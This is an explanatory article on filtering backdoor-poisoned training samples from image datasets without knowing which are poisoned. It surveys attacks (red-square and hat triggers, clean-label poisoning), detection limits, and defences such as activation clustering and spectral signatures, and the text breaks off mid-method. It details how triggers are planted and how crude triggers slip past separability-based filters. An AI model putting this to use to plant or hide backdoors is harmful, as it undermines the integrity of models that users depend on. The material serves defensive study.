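# Filtering Backdoored Training Samples by Symmetry and Structure, Without Poison Labels

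## Backdoor poisoning and what a filter has to find

Data poisoning means manipulating a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), sorts these attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error, while a targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few particular inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally on every other input.

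In the best-known early example of backdoor poisoning, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) built a classifier for American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on signs without the sticker.

One defence is a filter, a procedure that finds the training samples the attacker altered or inserted and removes them before the final model is trained. Defenders usually don't have the few thousand samples labelled as poisoned or clean that would make filtering an ordinary classification problem.

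### A red square on one image in a hundred

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and horses. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a very simple backdoor in it. They made 500 poisoned samples by picking 1% of the images at random, adding a small red square to each, and changing its label to class 0, "airplane".

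Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels. In the 500 altered pictures, the animal or vehicle doesn't help predict the label, but the square predicts it every time. So the network learns the ten classes from the 49,500 clean images and learns to associate the square with "airplane" from the rest. When the attacker later pastes a red square onto a new photograph of a horse, the model classifies it as an airplane.

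The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on test images that played no part in training. Those images carry no red square, so the planted rule never comes into play. In a run with 1.5% of the data poisoned, Khaddaj and colleagues' model classified 86.6% of clean test images correctly. They then added the trigger to the same images and accuracy fell to 19.9%. (It could hardly fall below 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, the label the attacker wants, and "airplane" is the right answer for an aeroplane.)

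Further evidence for this comes from 100,000 models that the group trained on random halves of the 1%-poisoned dataset. Each half contained a different number of poisoned images, so the group could plot the models' output against that number. As the number rose, the output on images with the square moved steadily towards the attacker's label, while the output on clean images stayed flat. A defender who checks only clean images therefore won't detect the backdoor, whether the training set contains few poisoned images or many.

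The attack also works on models other than deep networks. In a small study, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) put a white 3×3-pixel square in the corner of 5% to 20% of the training images in two simple datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained three older kinds of classifier (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest). The classifiers assigned between 96.7% and 100% of triggered test images to the target class, while clean accuracy dropped by at most 1.2 points on digits and 3.3 on clothing. Randomly wrong labels with no trigger were easier to notice, at least in the linear models. Logistic regression lost 7 points on digits when a fifth of the labels were wrong. The random forest lost less than one point to wrong labels, but it assigned at least 99.2% of triggered images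 to the target class.

### Dirty labels, clean labels and the poisoning rate

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes the labels as well as the images. A person looking through the aeroplane folder would find horses in it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so the folder contains aeroplanes, some with a faint pattern. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) regard clean-label attacks as the more serious threat because checking images against their labels does not expose them.

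That stealth makes the attack weaker. In a clean-label attack, the real aeroplane in the image also predicts the label, so the network may learn to rely on the aeroplane instead of the trigger. At a 1.5% poisoning rate, the clean-label attack that Khaddaj and colleagues tried left accuracy on triggered images at 75.6%, against 19.9% for the dirty-label attack above. At a 5% rate, accuracy under the clean-label attack fell to 41.9%.

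The poisoning rate, ε, is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used rates from 0.1% to 10% in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. But many filters examine one class at a time, and the poisoned share of the target class can be far higher than ε. In the red-square example, about 5,450 images end up with the label "airplane", and 500 of them are poisoned, roughly one in eleven. The gap widens as the number of classes grows. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They poisoned 0.25% of the training set, which was half of the target class.

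### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that a trained model assigns to the target class. Khan and Abusaqer exclude test images that truly belong to that class, so that a correct answer does not count as a success for the attacker.

A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Because there are so many clean samples, a filter with a low false positive rate can still flag a large number of them. In one CIFAR-10 test at ε = 1%, Yang and colleagues' filter, called SCR, flagged 98.2% of the poisoned images (about 491) and 1.02% of the clean ones (about 505).

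Most filters begin by giving every sample a suspicion score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well these scores rank poisoned samples above clean ones, before anyone chooses a cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 100% means a perfect ordering and 50% means chance. Because AUROC averages over the whole ranking and a filter removes only the top, a filter can be effective even when the AUROC is low. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, the scores had an AUROC of only 74.4%, but removing the top tenth of the ranking and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 49.6% to 84.1%.

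Many of these scores come from inside the network and not from raw pixels. A neural network works in layers, and in the notation of Gu and colleagues layer *i* computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), with a_0 the input,

where w_i and b_i are numbers set by training and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The vector a_i at some chosen layer is the network's representation of the input. Two photographs of cats may differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar representations, because training has pushed the network to treat them alike. A trigger that the network has learned can leave a mark there too.

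### What the defender has and lacks

A filter makes sense only if the defender holds the training data. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a backdoor can reach a user. The user may train on a downloaded dataset that is poisoned, give a clean dataset to an outside company that does the training dishonestly, or download a finished model that already contains the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had the second case in mind. Filtering helps in the first case but not in the second, where the data was clean when the user handed it over.

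Yang and colleagues spell out the usual terms. The attacker contributes some of the data and has no hand in the training. The defender has the whole dataset and controls the training, down to the choice of network. What the defender lacks is the trigger, the kind of attack, the target class and the poisoning rate, and also any assurance that there is poison at all. That last gap is easy to forget. A rule of always discarding the most suspicious tenth would cost a perfectly clean CIFAR-10 5,000 good images. (SCR, run on unpoisoned versions of three datasets, removed nothing.)

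Published comparisons sometimes give a filter information that a real defender would not have. Yang and colleagues, for example, report that in their tests they gave SPECTRE, an older filter, the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

Wu and colleagues group defences by stage. Some detect poisoned samples before the final training, while others resist the backdoor during training, repair a finished model, or screen inputs once the model is in use. These categories overlap a little. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) class as a training-time defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, splits the dataset and discards the poisoned part, so it counts as a filter here.

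Filtering differs more clearly from model repair. A filter produces a dataset on which the defender can train any network, while repair produces one altered model, typically after further training on a small clean set, and leaves the poisoned data unchanged. The two also respond differently to higher poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that attack success after most of the filtering defences rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the filters missed more poisoned samples. After repair by further training, attack success rose at first and then dropped sharply. They tentatively suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean data less tightly, so the extra training changes it more.

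### Two meanings of "without labels"

In this field, "label" can mean a class label or a poison label. A class label records what a picture shows, such as a cat or an aeroplane, while a poison label would record whether somebody has tampered with the picture. An unsupervised filter works without poison labels but may still use class labels. Some filters, for example, compare each picture labelled "aeroplane" with the others in that class.

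Some training data has no class labels as well as no poison labels, such as photographs from which a network learns general visual features before it is trained for a specific task. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers have also studied poisoning in this setting, called unsupervised learning. A filter for such data cannot search each class for outliers or check whether a picture matches its label. Below, "without labels" means without poison labels unless otherwise noted.

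A reference set is a small collection of samples that somebody has verified as clean, a middle ground between having poison labels and having none. SCR uses 30 samples per class, which comes to 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The set shows how samples normally vary within a class, so the filter is less likely to flag an unusual but clean aeroplane. It also helps the defender choose a threshold, because they can see how high clean samples score and flag whatever scores well above them.

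Verifying that a reference set is clean takes effort. If the defender skipped this step and drew 30 "airplane" images at random from the red-square dataset, two or three would probably be poisoned. A person would spot a red square, but Li and colleagues describe many triggers that people cannot see. Zhao and Wressnegger call defence without a clean reference set the most practical setting, and an exceptionally difficult one. A method that needs a clean reference set is not fully unsupervised, and its results do not apply to a defender who has no trusted data.

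### Structure, symmetry and the order of work

Without examples marked as poisoned, a filter has to rely on a structural assumption, meaning a stated regularity in the clean data, the trigger or the model's behaviour that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every filter needs such an assumption. A common one is latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of a class lie apart in representation space. In the red-square dataset, this would mean that the horses and frogs in the aeroplane class form a separate cluster from the real aeroplanes.

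Another source of structure is symmetry, a set of transformations that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a classifier should give the same answer for a photograph of a cat and its mirror image. If the picture is poisoned, the model may change its answer, because that answer depends on the square and mirroring moves the square to the other side. One measure of this is the consistency score, the share of transformed copies on which the model keeps its original prediction.

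Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the task. For example, a mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign. If a defender mirrors road signs, a good classifier will correctly change its prediction on clean images, and a filter that flags every change will discard those images.

The defender chooses an assumption first, because the rest of the work depends on it. The next step is to score the samples. This often requires training a model on the suspect data, backdoor included, which the defender uses only for scoring. The defender then decides how many of the highest-scoring samples to remove. After removing them, the defender discards any scoring model, trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and checks whether the backdoor is gone.

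Ordinary accuracy cannot show whether a filter has removed the poison. Yang and colleagues removed the images that SCR had flagged in CIFAR-10 and retrained; for comparison, they removed the same number from each class at random. Averaged over the attacks, clean accuracy was 94.61% after SCR and 94.58% after random removal. Attack success was 0.54% after SCR and 93.56% after random removal. The researchers could measure attack success because they had planted the triggers themselves, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot run the same test.

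## Choosing an assumption: why no filter works on every backdoor

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every filter needs a structural assumption. Their two conditions for a successful backdoor are effectiveness (the trigger works) and imperceptibility (accuracy on ordinary inputs stays about what it would be after training on the clean set). Neither condition depends on where the trigger pattern came from, so a pattern that was in the data all along can also work as a trigger.

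### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

To show how natural a trigger can look, the group used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures and left the labels unchanged, so every cat label was still correct. The edited pictures were odd but plausible. After training on them, the model was more likely to classify an image from another class as a cat when they added a hat to it.

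The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, and the group points out that careful editing or an image generator could do better. Suppose an attacker made the hats look perfectly real. The dataset could then be identical, pixel for pixel, to one from an honest collector who happened to photograph a lot of cats in hats. A filter that receives only the dataset has to give the same output in both cases, so it must either flag the hats and throw away the honest collector's clean data or miss the attack.

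An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues showing that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images from other classes makes a model more likely to predict "deer". Both patterns behave like triggers, but the training data contains no poisoned samples for a filter to find.

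Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that filtering out backdoored samples is ill-defined without assumptions, because finding a trigger is no different from finding hats, backgrounds or any other feature that happens to go with a label. Their examples prove that such cases exist, but not how often a filter will encounter them.

### Why robust statistics escapes the problem

Many filters borrow methods from robust statistics, the study of estimation when some of the data is corrupt. Statisticians can prove that these methods work because they assume the clean data follows a known kind of distribution.

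Suppose 990 of 1,000 numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversary chooses the other ten. To move the average by 0.1, those ten must average about 10. A bell curve practically never produces a value ten standard deviations from its centre, so a statistician who knows the shape of the curve can confidently delete them. Without that knowledge, the statistician can't rule out that the clump around 10 is a small but genuine group.

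The usual assumption, called sub-Gaussianity, is somewhat looser than a perfect bell curve and requires only that extreme values become rare at least as fast as they do under one. Theorists still state their results for a given family of distributions. For example, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study which families a learner can still learn when an adversary sees the samples and tampers with them.

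Photographs have almost no such description. If a few dozen pictures in the "dog" class look unlike the rest, they may be poisoned, or they may show a rare breed. The defender needs other knowledge to decide.

### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by four kinds of assumption and give a case where each one fails. These cases also suggest when a defender could reasonably rely on each assumption.

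| Assumption | How the defence uses it | What breaks it | When it is a reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent separability: poisoned and clean samples of a class lie apart in representation space | Flags outliers among the representations | An attack that keeps the two groups close together | The attacker probably did not plan for this kind of filter |
| Form of the trigger: it has a certain size, shape or strength | Searches for patterns of that form | A trigger of another form, such as the hat | The defender knows what kinds of alteration could pass unnoticed in this data |
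| Effect on the model: poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Flags samples that don't help the model with the rest of the data | A clean-label attack whose samples are still useful for the ordinary task | The main worry is that somebody has changed labels |
| Structure of the clean data: features common enough to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy | Trains so that a few samples cannot change the answer | Rare features that the model needs | Classes are large and uniform, and the attacker could add only a handful of samples |

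Khaddaj and colleagues tested inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), a defence that relies on the effect-on-the-model assumption, on several clean-label attacks. In one that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, ISPL raised accuracy on triggered images from 52.1% to only 71.3%, while accuracy on clean images was 86.0%. This fits the breaking case in the table. But against two other clean-label attacks, ISPL brought accuracy on triggered images to about 86%. So clean labels alone don't defeat the assumption, and the details of the attack matter.

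The assumption about clean data supports the strongest guarantees, including certificates that no attack below a certain size can succeed. But real datasets contain many features that appear in only a few examples and still matter for accuracy. A method that ignores anything the model could have learned from a few samples also ignores these features. Khaddaj and colleagues say that in practice, such methods keep competitive accuracy only if their guarantees are limited to a small number of poisoned samples.

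A filter based on symmetry relies on two assumptions, one about the trigger and one about how the model responds to it. Mirroring an image moves a square in the corner but doesn't change an overall colour tint, so a mirror test may detect the square and miss the tint.

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the feature that changes the model's output fastest as more examples containing it are added to the training set.

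A defender who can't decide between two assumptions can run a filter based on each and remove every sample that either one flags. The attacker then has to violate both assumptions. However, this also discards more clean data. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean samples, the pair may discard up to 2%.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

The hat example is informal, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit by treating detection as a guessing game.

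Clean samples come from a distribution P₀ and backdoored ones from a distribution P_b. A fair coin decides which kind of training set to make. On one side of the coin, all N samples come from P₀. On the other, they come from the mixture

P₁ = εP_b + (1 − ε)P₀,

where ε is the poisoning rate. Someone trains a model on the result. The detector receives the model, together with some extra clean samples, and guesses how the coin landed. Its risk is the probability that it guesses wrong, so a risk of 1/2 is no better than tossing another coin. Pichler and colleagues call a detector α-error if its risk is at most α for every pair of distributions P₀ and P_b that the rules allow. A detector that meets this standard is universal, since it works without knowing anything about the attacker.

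The rules have to exclude some pairs, because if P_b were the same as P₀, there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues therefore require the two distributions to be far apart: TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample. When β is small, a detector that knew both distributions could do better than random guessing after seeing a single training sample.

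Next they give the detector more help than any real defender has. It may inspect the training set itself, and it knows P₀ exactly. Only P_b remains unknown. They prove that even this detector is no better than a coin toss in the worst case if there are infinitely many possible samples. If the number of possible samples is finite (they call it the alphabet size and write it |𝒳|), an α-error detector needs a training set of at least

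N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|𝒳| − 1) log(1/2α)).

For a large alphabet, this is close to √(β|𝒳| log(1/2α)), so the number of training samples must grow with the square root of the number of possible samples.

A simple case helps explain the square root. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over an enormous set of possible images, and the attacker always picks from a secret thousandth of that set. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.999, close to the maximum. Yet each poisoned image, taken alone, is an ordinary clean image. The only sign of the attack is that images repeat more often than they would in clean data, and in a set that large a defender might never see a repeat. This is the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once a group's size is around the square root of the number of days in the year.

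A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^3072 different images. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least 10^3697 training samples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For handwritten digits in pure black and white, the bound is 10^116. It is much lower for tables of categories, at about 10^9 for the Adult census data and about ten for Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements.

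Very small alphabets are a true exception. Pichler and colleagues prove that an α-error detector with knowledge of P₀ exists whenever

α > 2|𝒳| exp(−2Nε²(1 − β)²/|𝒳|²).

If only ten different samples were possible and a tenth of the data was poisoned, about 26,500 training samples would be enough for a risk of 10%. This number grows quickly with the size of the alphabet, and for one the size of Iris's, the same formula gives about 4 × 10^15 samples. The lower bound of ten doesn't mean that universal detection is feasible for Iris, because the theorems don't establish whether it is possible with sample sizes between the two bounds.

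The theorem is about the worst case over all distributions, including clean data that looks nothing like photographs, so it does not settle whether a filter can work on a set of photographs. It also requires only that P_b be far from P₀, not that P_b make a model respond to a trigger, so some of the attacks it covers would be useless to an attacker. But a working attack can also escape detection, as Pichler and colleagues showed with a toy example of 150 data points, half of them poisoned. The backdoor changed the classifier's decisions but did not affect the one summary of the data that the detector checked. The detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to count as a detection.

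Pichler and colleagues say that their work does not rule out detection in specific settings, and they point to published methods that succeed. They also prove that a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows P_b, provided the allowed distributions are restricted enough for a program to learn, from clean samples alone, to recognise data from a different distribution. A structural assumption provides such a restriction. For example, if clean photographs never contain a red square, a defender who knows this does not need a universal detector.

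The guessing game is to decide whether a dataset contains poison, while a filter must identify which samples are poisoned. A filter that flagged at least one sample in every poisoned dataset and none in clean ones would also win the game, so no such filter can exist for all distributions. Pichler and colleagues also complain that most defence papers test only on backdoored models and never report how often the defence flags clean ones.

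Filtering the training data cannot help when a dishonest trainer hides an undetectable backdoor in the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a cryptographic result on this separate problem, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) gave a newer one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball and the antlers are two hand-picked examples. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for more. They downloaded 54 models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text, all trained normally on clean data. For each known kind of backdoor attack, they optimized a pattern of that kind to push inputs towards a chosen class, with a penalty to keep it no larger than the version an attacker would plant. They found 315 "inherent backdoors", with at least one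 in every model.

One was a patch for a standard ImageNet classifier. It covers 0.9% of the picture and made the classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. A planted patch used for comparison covers 4.6%. In a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the single word "tomatoes" caused errors on 90% of test samples.

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of trigger. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches worked on 88.3% of images on average, and triggers that replaced half the picture worked on almost all images. Triggers that slightly warp the image worked on only 31.5%. Tao and colleagues infer that the warping trigger has no natural counterpart, because real objects don't bend in that way. If they are right, some planted triggers are easier to distinguish from natural features than others, and a filter could use an assumption about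 the trigger's form to detect them.

Tao and colleagues name the dataset as the main cause. They trained three models on random 80% portions of the training data and searched each model for a patch that works as a trigger. A patch found in one model succeeded on the others between 81% and 96% of the time, and all the patches were mostly blue. The overlap between portions weakens this evidence, because any two share about four-fifths of their images. Triggers also carried over between models with different architectures, usually with success rates above 70%.

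The program found the 315 patterns by probing trained models, and a given patch may not come from any particular group of training images. A filter that scores training samples might then have nothing to remove. The count is therefore better evidence that clean models have weaknesses than that clean datasets contain many samples resembling poison.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, come closer to the filter's problem because they begin with the data. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. When they added the remaining patterns to images, the models' predictions shifted predictably. The effect was more targeted than ordinary image corruption and carried over between architectures. They explain that earlier work usually found such patterns by optimising against a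 model, and they wanted to know whether the dataset's statistics would be enough. A predictable shift is still weaker than the full control over the model's answer that a planted trigger is meant to provide.

Natural triggers cause false alarms for defenders. Tao and colleagues ran three existing scanners, programs that search a finished model for planted triggers, on their clean models. The scanners found 24, 53 and 65 backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on detecting planted backdoors, calls it a primary concern that a defence may mistake a natural weakness in a clean model for an attack.

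### If real attackers are crude

This may seem too pessimistic, since few attackers will bother to dress cats convincingly, and a filter that catches coloured squares may be good enough.

Experience with other attacks on machine learning gives this view some support. Researchers often attack a finished model by computing gradients, which show how to change an input to alter the model's answer most. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who does this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on network security systems and considers simple, blind changes the more practical threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial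 Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented "real-world" attacks and notes that academics staged some of them without malice.

But that evidence is about tampering with the inputs of a finished model. Poisoning is harder to notice, so we can infer less from a lack of known cases. A subtle backdoor can also be technically simple, since pasting hats onto cats requires no gradients or knowledge of the filter.

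Crude triggers can also get past a filter that relies on the wrong assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues used triggers as simple as a single black pixel or a 3×3 black square. Under their dirty-label attack at a 1.5% poisoning rate, accuracy on triggered images was 19.9% without a filter. Activation clustering and SPECTRE, which both rely on latent separability, left it almost unchanged at 19.7% and 20.2%, although nobody had designed the attack to evade them. ISPL raised it to 86.2%.

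If attackers use patterns that never occur in clean data, a well-chosen assumption can hold almost all the time, so the argument from indistinguishability doesn't imply that filters will fail against ordinary attackers. But a good result against coloured squares isn't evidence that a filter will catch triggers such as hats, which also occur in clean data.

### Whether to remove natural shortcuts too

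Suppose a filter flags clean pictures of cats in hats. A benchmark would count these as false positives, but a model trained on them might well call any animal in a hat a cat, so removing them may help the defender.

This makes sense from a model user's point of view, because an attacker can exploit a natural shortcut as easily as a planted one, and the resulting mistake is just as harmful. Mandal and colleagues want dataset audits to treat such patterns as a possible route of attack as well as a source of bias. Khaddaj and colleagues use a similar argument to defend their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one.

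Deleting samples is a poor way to remove a backdoor when the trigger is also good evidence for the class. To stop a model from associating tennis balls with "tennis ball", a filter would have to delete the whole class. Antlers are also good evidence for "deer", but the model gives them too much weight when the rest of the picture shows a horse. Removing deer with antlers would make it worse at recognising deer. Adding correctly labelled pictures of other animals next to antlers would train it to use the rest of the picture. Tao and colleagues likewise suspect that more varied data would reduce inherent backdoors, and they report that further training designed to harden a model may remove some of them.

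Deleting dirty-label poison, such as a horse with a red square and the label "airplane", by contrast removes almost nothing useful to the model. A filter can therefore reasonably report natural shortcuts as well as poison, as long as the defender inspects the flagged samples before deleting any. If those samples are correctly labelled and the pattern belongs to the class, collecting counterexamples is usually better than deleting the samples.

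The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* uses "natural vulnerabilities" in place of "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. If a supplier's pictures teach a model a bad shortcut, a company can drop them without determining how the shortcut got there. But to accuse the supplier of poisoning, it needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as the original files or a record of who edited them.

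## Filtering by the geometry of learned features

A filter that relies on latent separability treats each sample's representation as a point and looks for a group of points that lie apart from the rest of their class.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect such a group. A poisoned network assigns both a real aeroplane and a horse with a red square to "airplane", but it responds to aeroplane features in the first image and to horse features and the square in the second. The activations that lead to the shared label therefore differ.

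In the formulas below, ε is the poisoned share of a single class.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' filter, activation clustering, has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the samples by class and reduce each one's activations to ten numbers. (Distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions.) The reduction uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
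4. Split each class in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.
5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is entirely clean. Chen and colleagues tried three rules for that step.

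If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a fifth of a class, one rule is to treat any cluster smaller than that as suspicious. In tests, clean classes often split nearly in half, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Eight of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but the other two scored 0.10 and 0.09. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a worse overlap for naturally occurring triggers, with many sets of purely clean images scoring higher than sets that included triggered ones.

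The rule that Chen and colleagues recommend takes more computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. The new network should classify most real aeroplanes as aeroplanes, but horses with red squares as horses, because it never learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. The defender divides the number of samples that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below 1. In the tests, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The new network's classifications also suggest which class the poisoned samples came from, so the defender can correct their labels instead of deleting them.

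Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on the signs or the reviews. But the poisoned shares ranged from 10% to 33% of a class, which is a lot of poison. (With the traffic signs they had little choice, because they couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.)

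### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in space instead of two clusters. After training a network on the suspect data, they do the following for each class:

1. Take the representation R(x_i) of every sample from one of the later layers.
2. Compute the average representation R̂ of the class and subtract it from each one.
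3. Find the direction v along which these centred representations vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
4. Give each sample the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.

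The defender must supply the upper bound in step 5, and the filter removes the same number of samples from every class because the target class is unknown. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean, even if the filter removes every poisoned image.

Tran and colleagues tested this by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L. In most runs the filter left at most a handful of poisoned images. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. So a filter can miss some poisoned samples and still work, as long as too few remain to plant the backdoor.

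The method needs learned representations. When Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. They suggest that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well.

Researchers are still working on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, is about tuning it for models trained on program code.

### Why the squared projection finds the poison

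Suppose the clean and poisoned groups within a class each have variance 1 in every direction, and their averages are a distance Δ apart. Along the line from the clean average to the poisoned average, the clean group is centred at 0, the poisoned group at Δ, and the whole class at εΔ.

The variance of the whole class along the line is the variance within each group plus the variance between the two averages:

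1 + (1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε(Δ − εΔ)² = 1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

In any direction perpendicular to the line, the two groups have the same average, so the variance stays at 1. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the line that separates poisoned from clean, and a filter can find it without knowing which samples are which. Tran and colleagues derive the general version. If the clean and poisoned groups have covariance matrices Σ_D and Σ_W, and Δ is now the vector between their averages, the covariance of the mixture is

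Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

For a distance of 6 and a poisoned share of 5%, the variance along the line is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, well above the variance of 1 in other directions. Poisoned samples score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1, so the scores separate the groups clearly.

At a poisoned share of 0.5%, the variance is only 1.18. The poisoned samples are as far away as before, but there are too few of them to raise the variance much. Chance variation can hide an excess this small. In a clean class of 5,000 samples with 64-dimensional representations and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance is about (1 + √(64/5000))² = 1.24, by a standard approximation.

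Tran and colleagues prove that their method works when

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If this holds, there is a cutoff distance along v such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie within it.

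With σ = 1, the averages have to be about 11 apart at ε = 5% and about 35 apart at ε = 0.5%, so the example with Δ = 6 meets neither requirement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers distributions with many more extreme values than a bell curve, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. Two bell curves six standard deviations apart barely overlap, so the method can succeed on them without the guarantee.

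### When clean data varies more than the poison

Clean samples in real classes vary more in some directions than in others, but the derivation assumed that they vary equally in all directions. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, might vary a lot between close-ups on a runway and small shapes in the sky.

Suppose the data has variance 4 along one such direction, perpendicular to the line between the averages. At ε = 5%, the variance along the line is only 2.71, so spectral signatures will pick the wrong direction. The poisoned samples are spread along it in the same way as the clean ones, so the scores don't distinguish between them. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples, removing the 375 highest scores would on average remove about 19 poisoned samples and 356 clean ones.

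Whitening corrects this by rescaling the data until the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. Here, the defender divides positions along the wide direction by 2, the clean standard deviation. The variance in that direction falls from 4 to 1, while the variance along the line stays at 2.71, so the line is now the top direction.

But the rescaling has to use the variance of the clean samples alone, and the defender doesn't know which samples those are. Rescaling by the variance of the whole class would also shrink the variance along the line from 2.71 to 1, so no direction would stand out.

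### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, use robust statistics to estimate the clean covariance from the mixed data. For a given class, their filter works as follows:

1. Centre the representations and keep only the k directions with the greatest variance.
2. Apply a robust estimator, which takes an assumed poisoned share and returns estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ of the clean mean and covariance.
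3. Whiten every sample: h̃_i = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h_i − μ̂), where h_i is the sample's reduced representation.
4. Score the whitened samples and, as in spectral signatures, remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.

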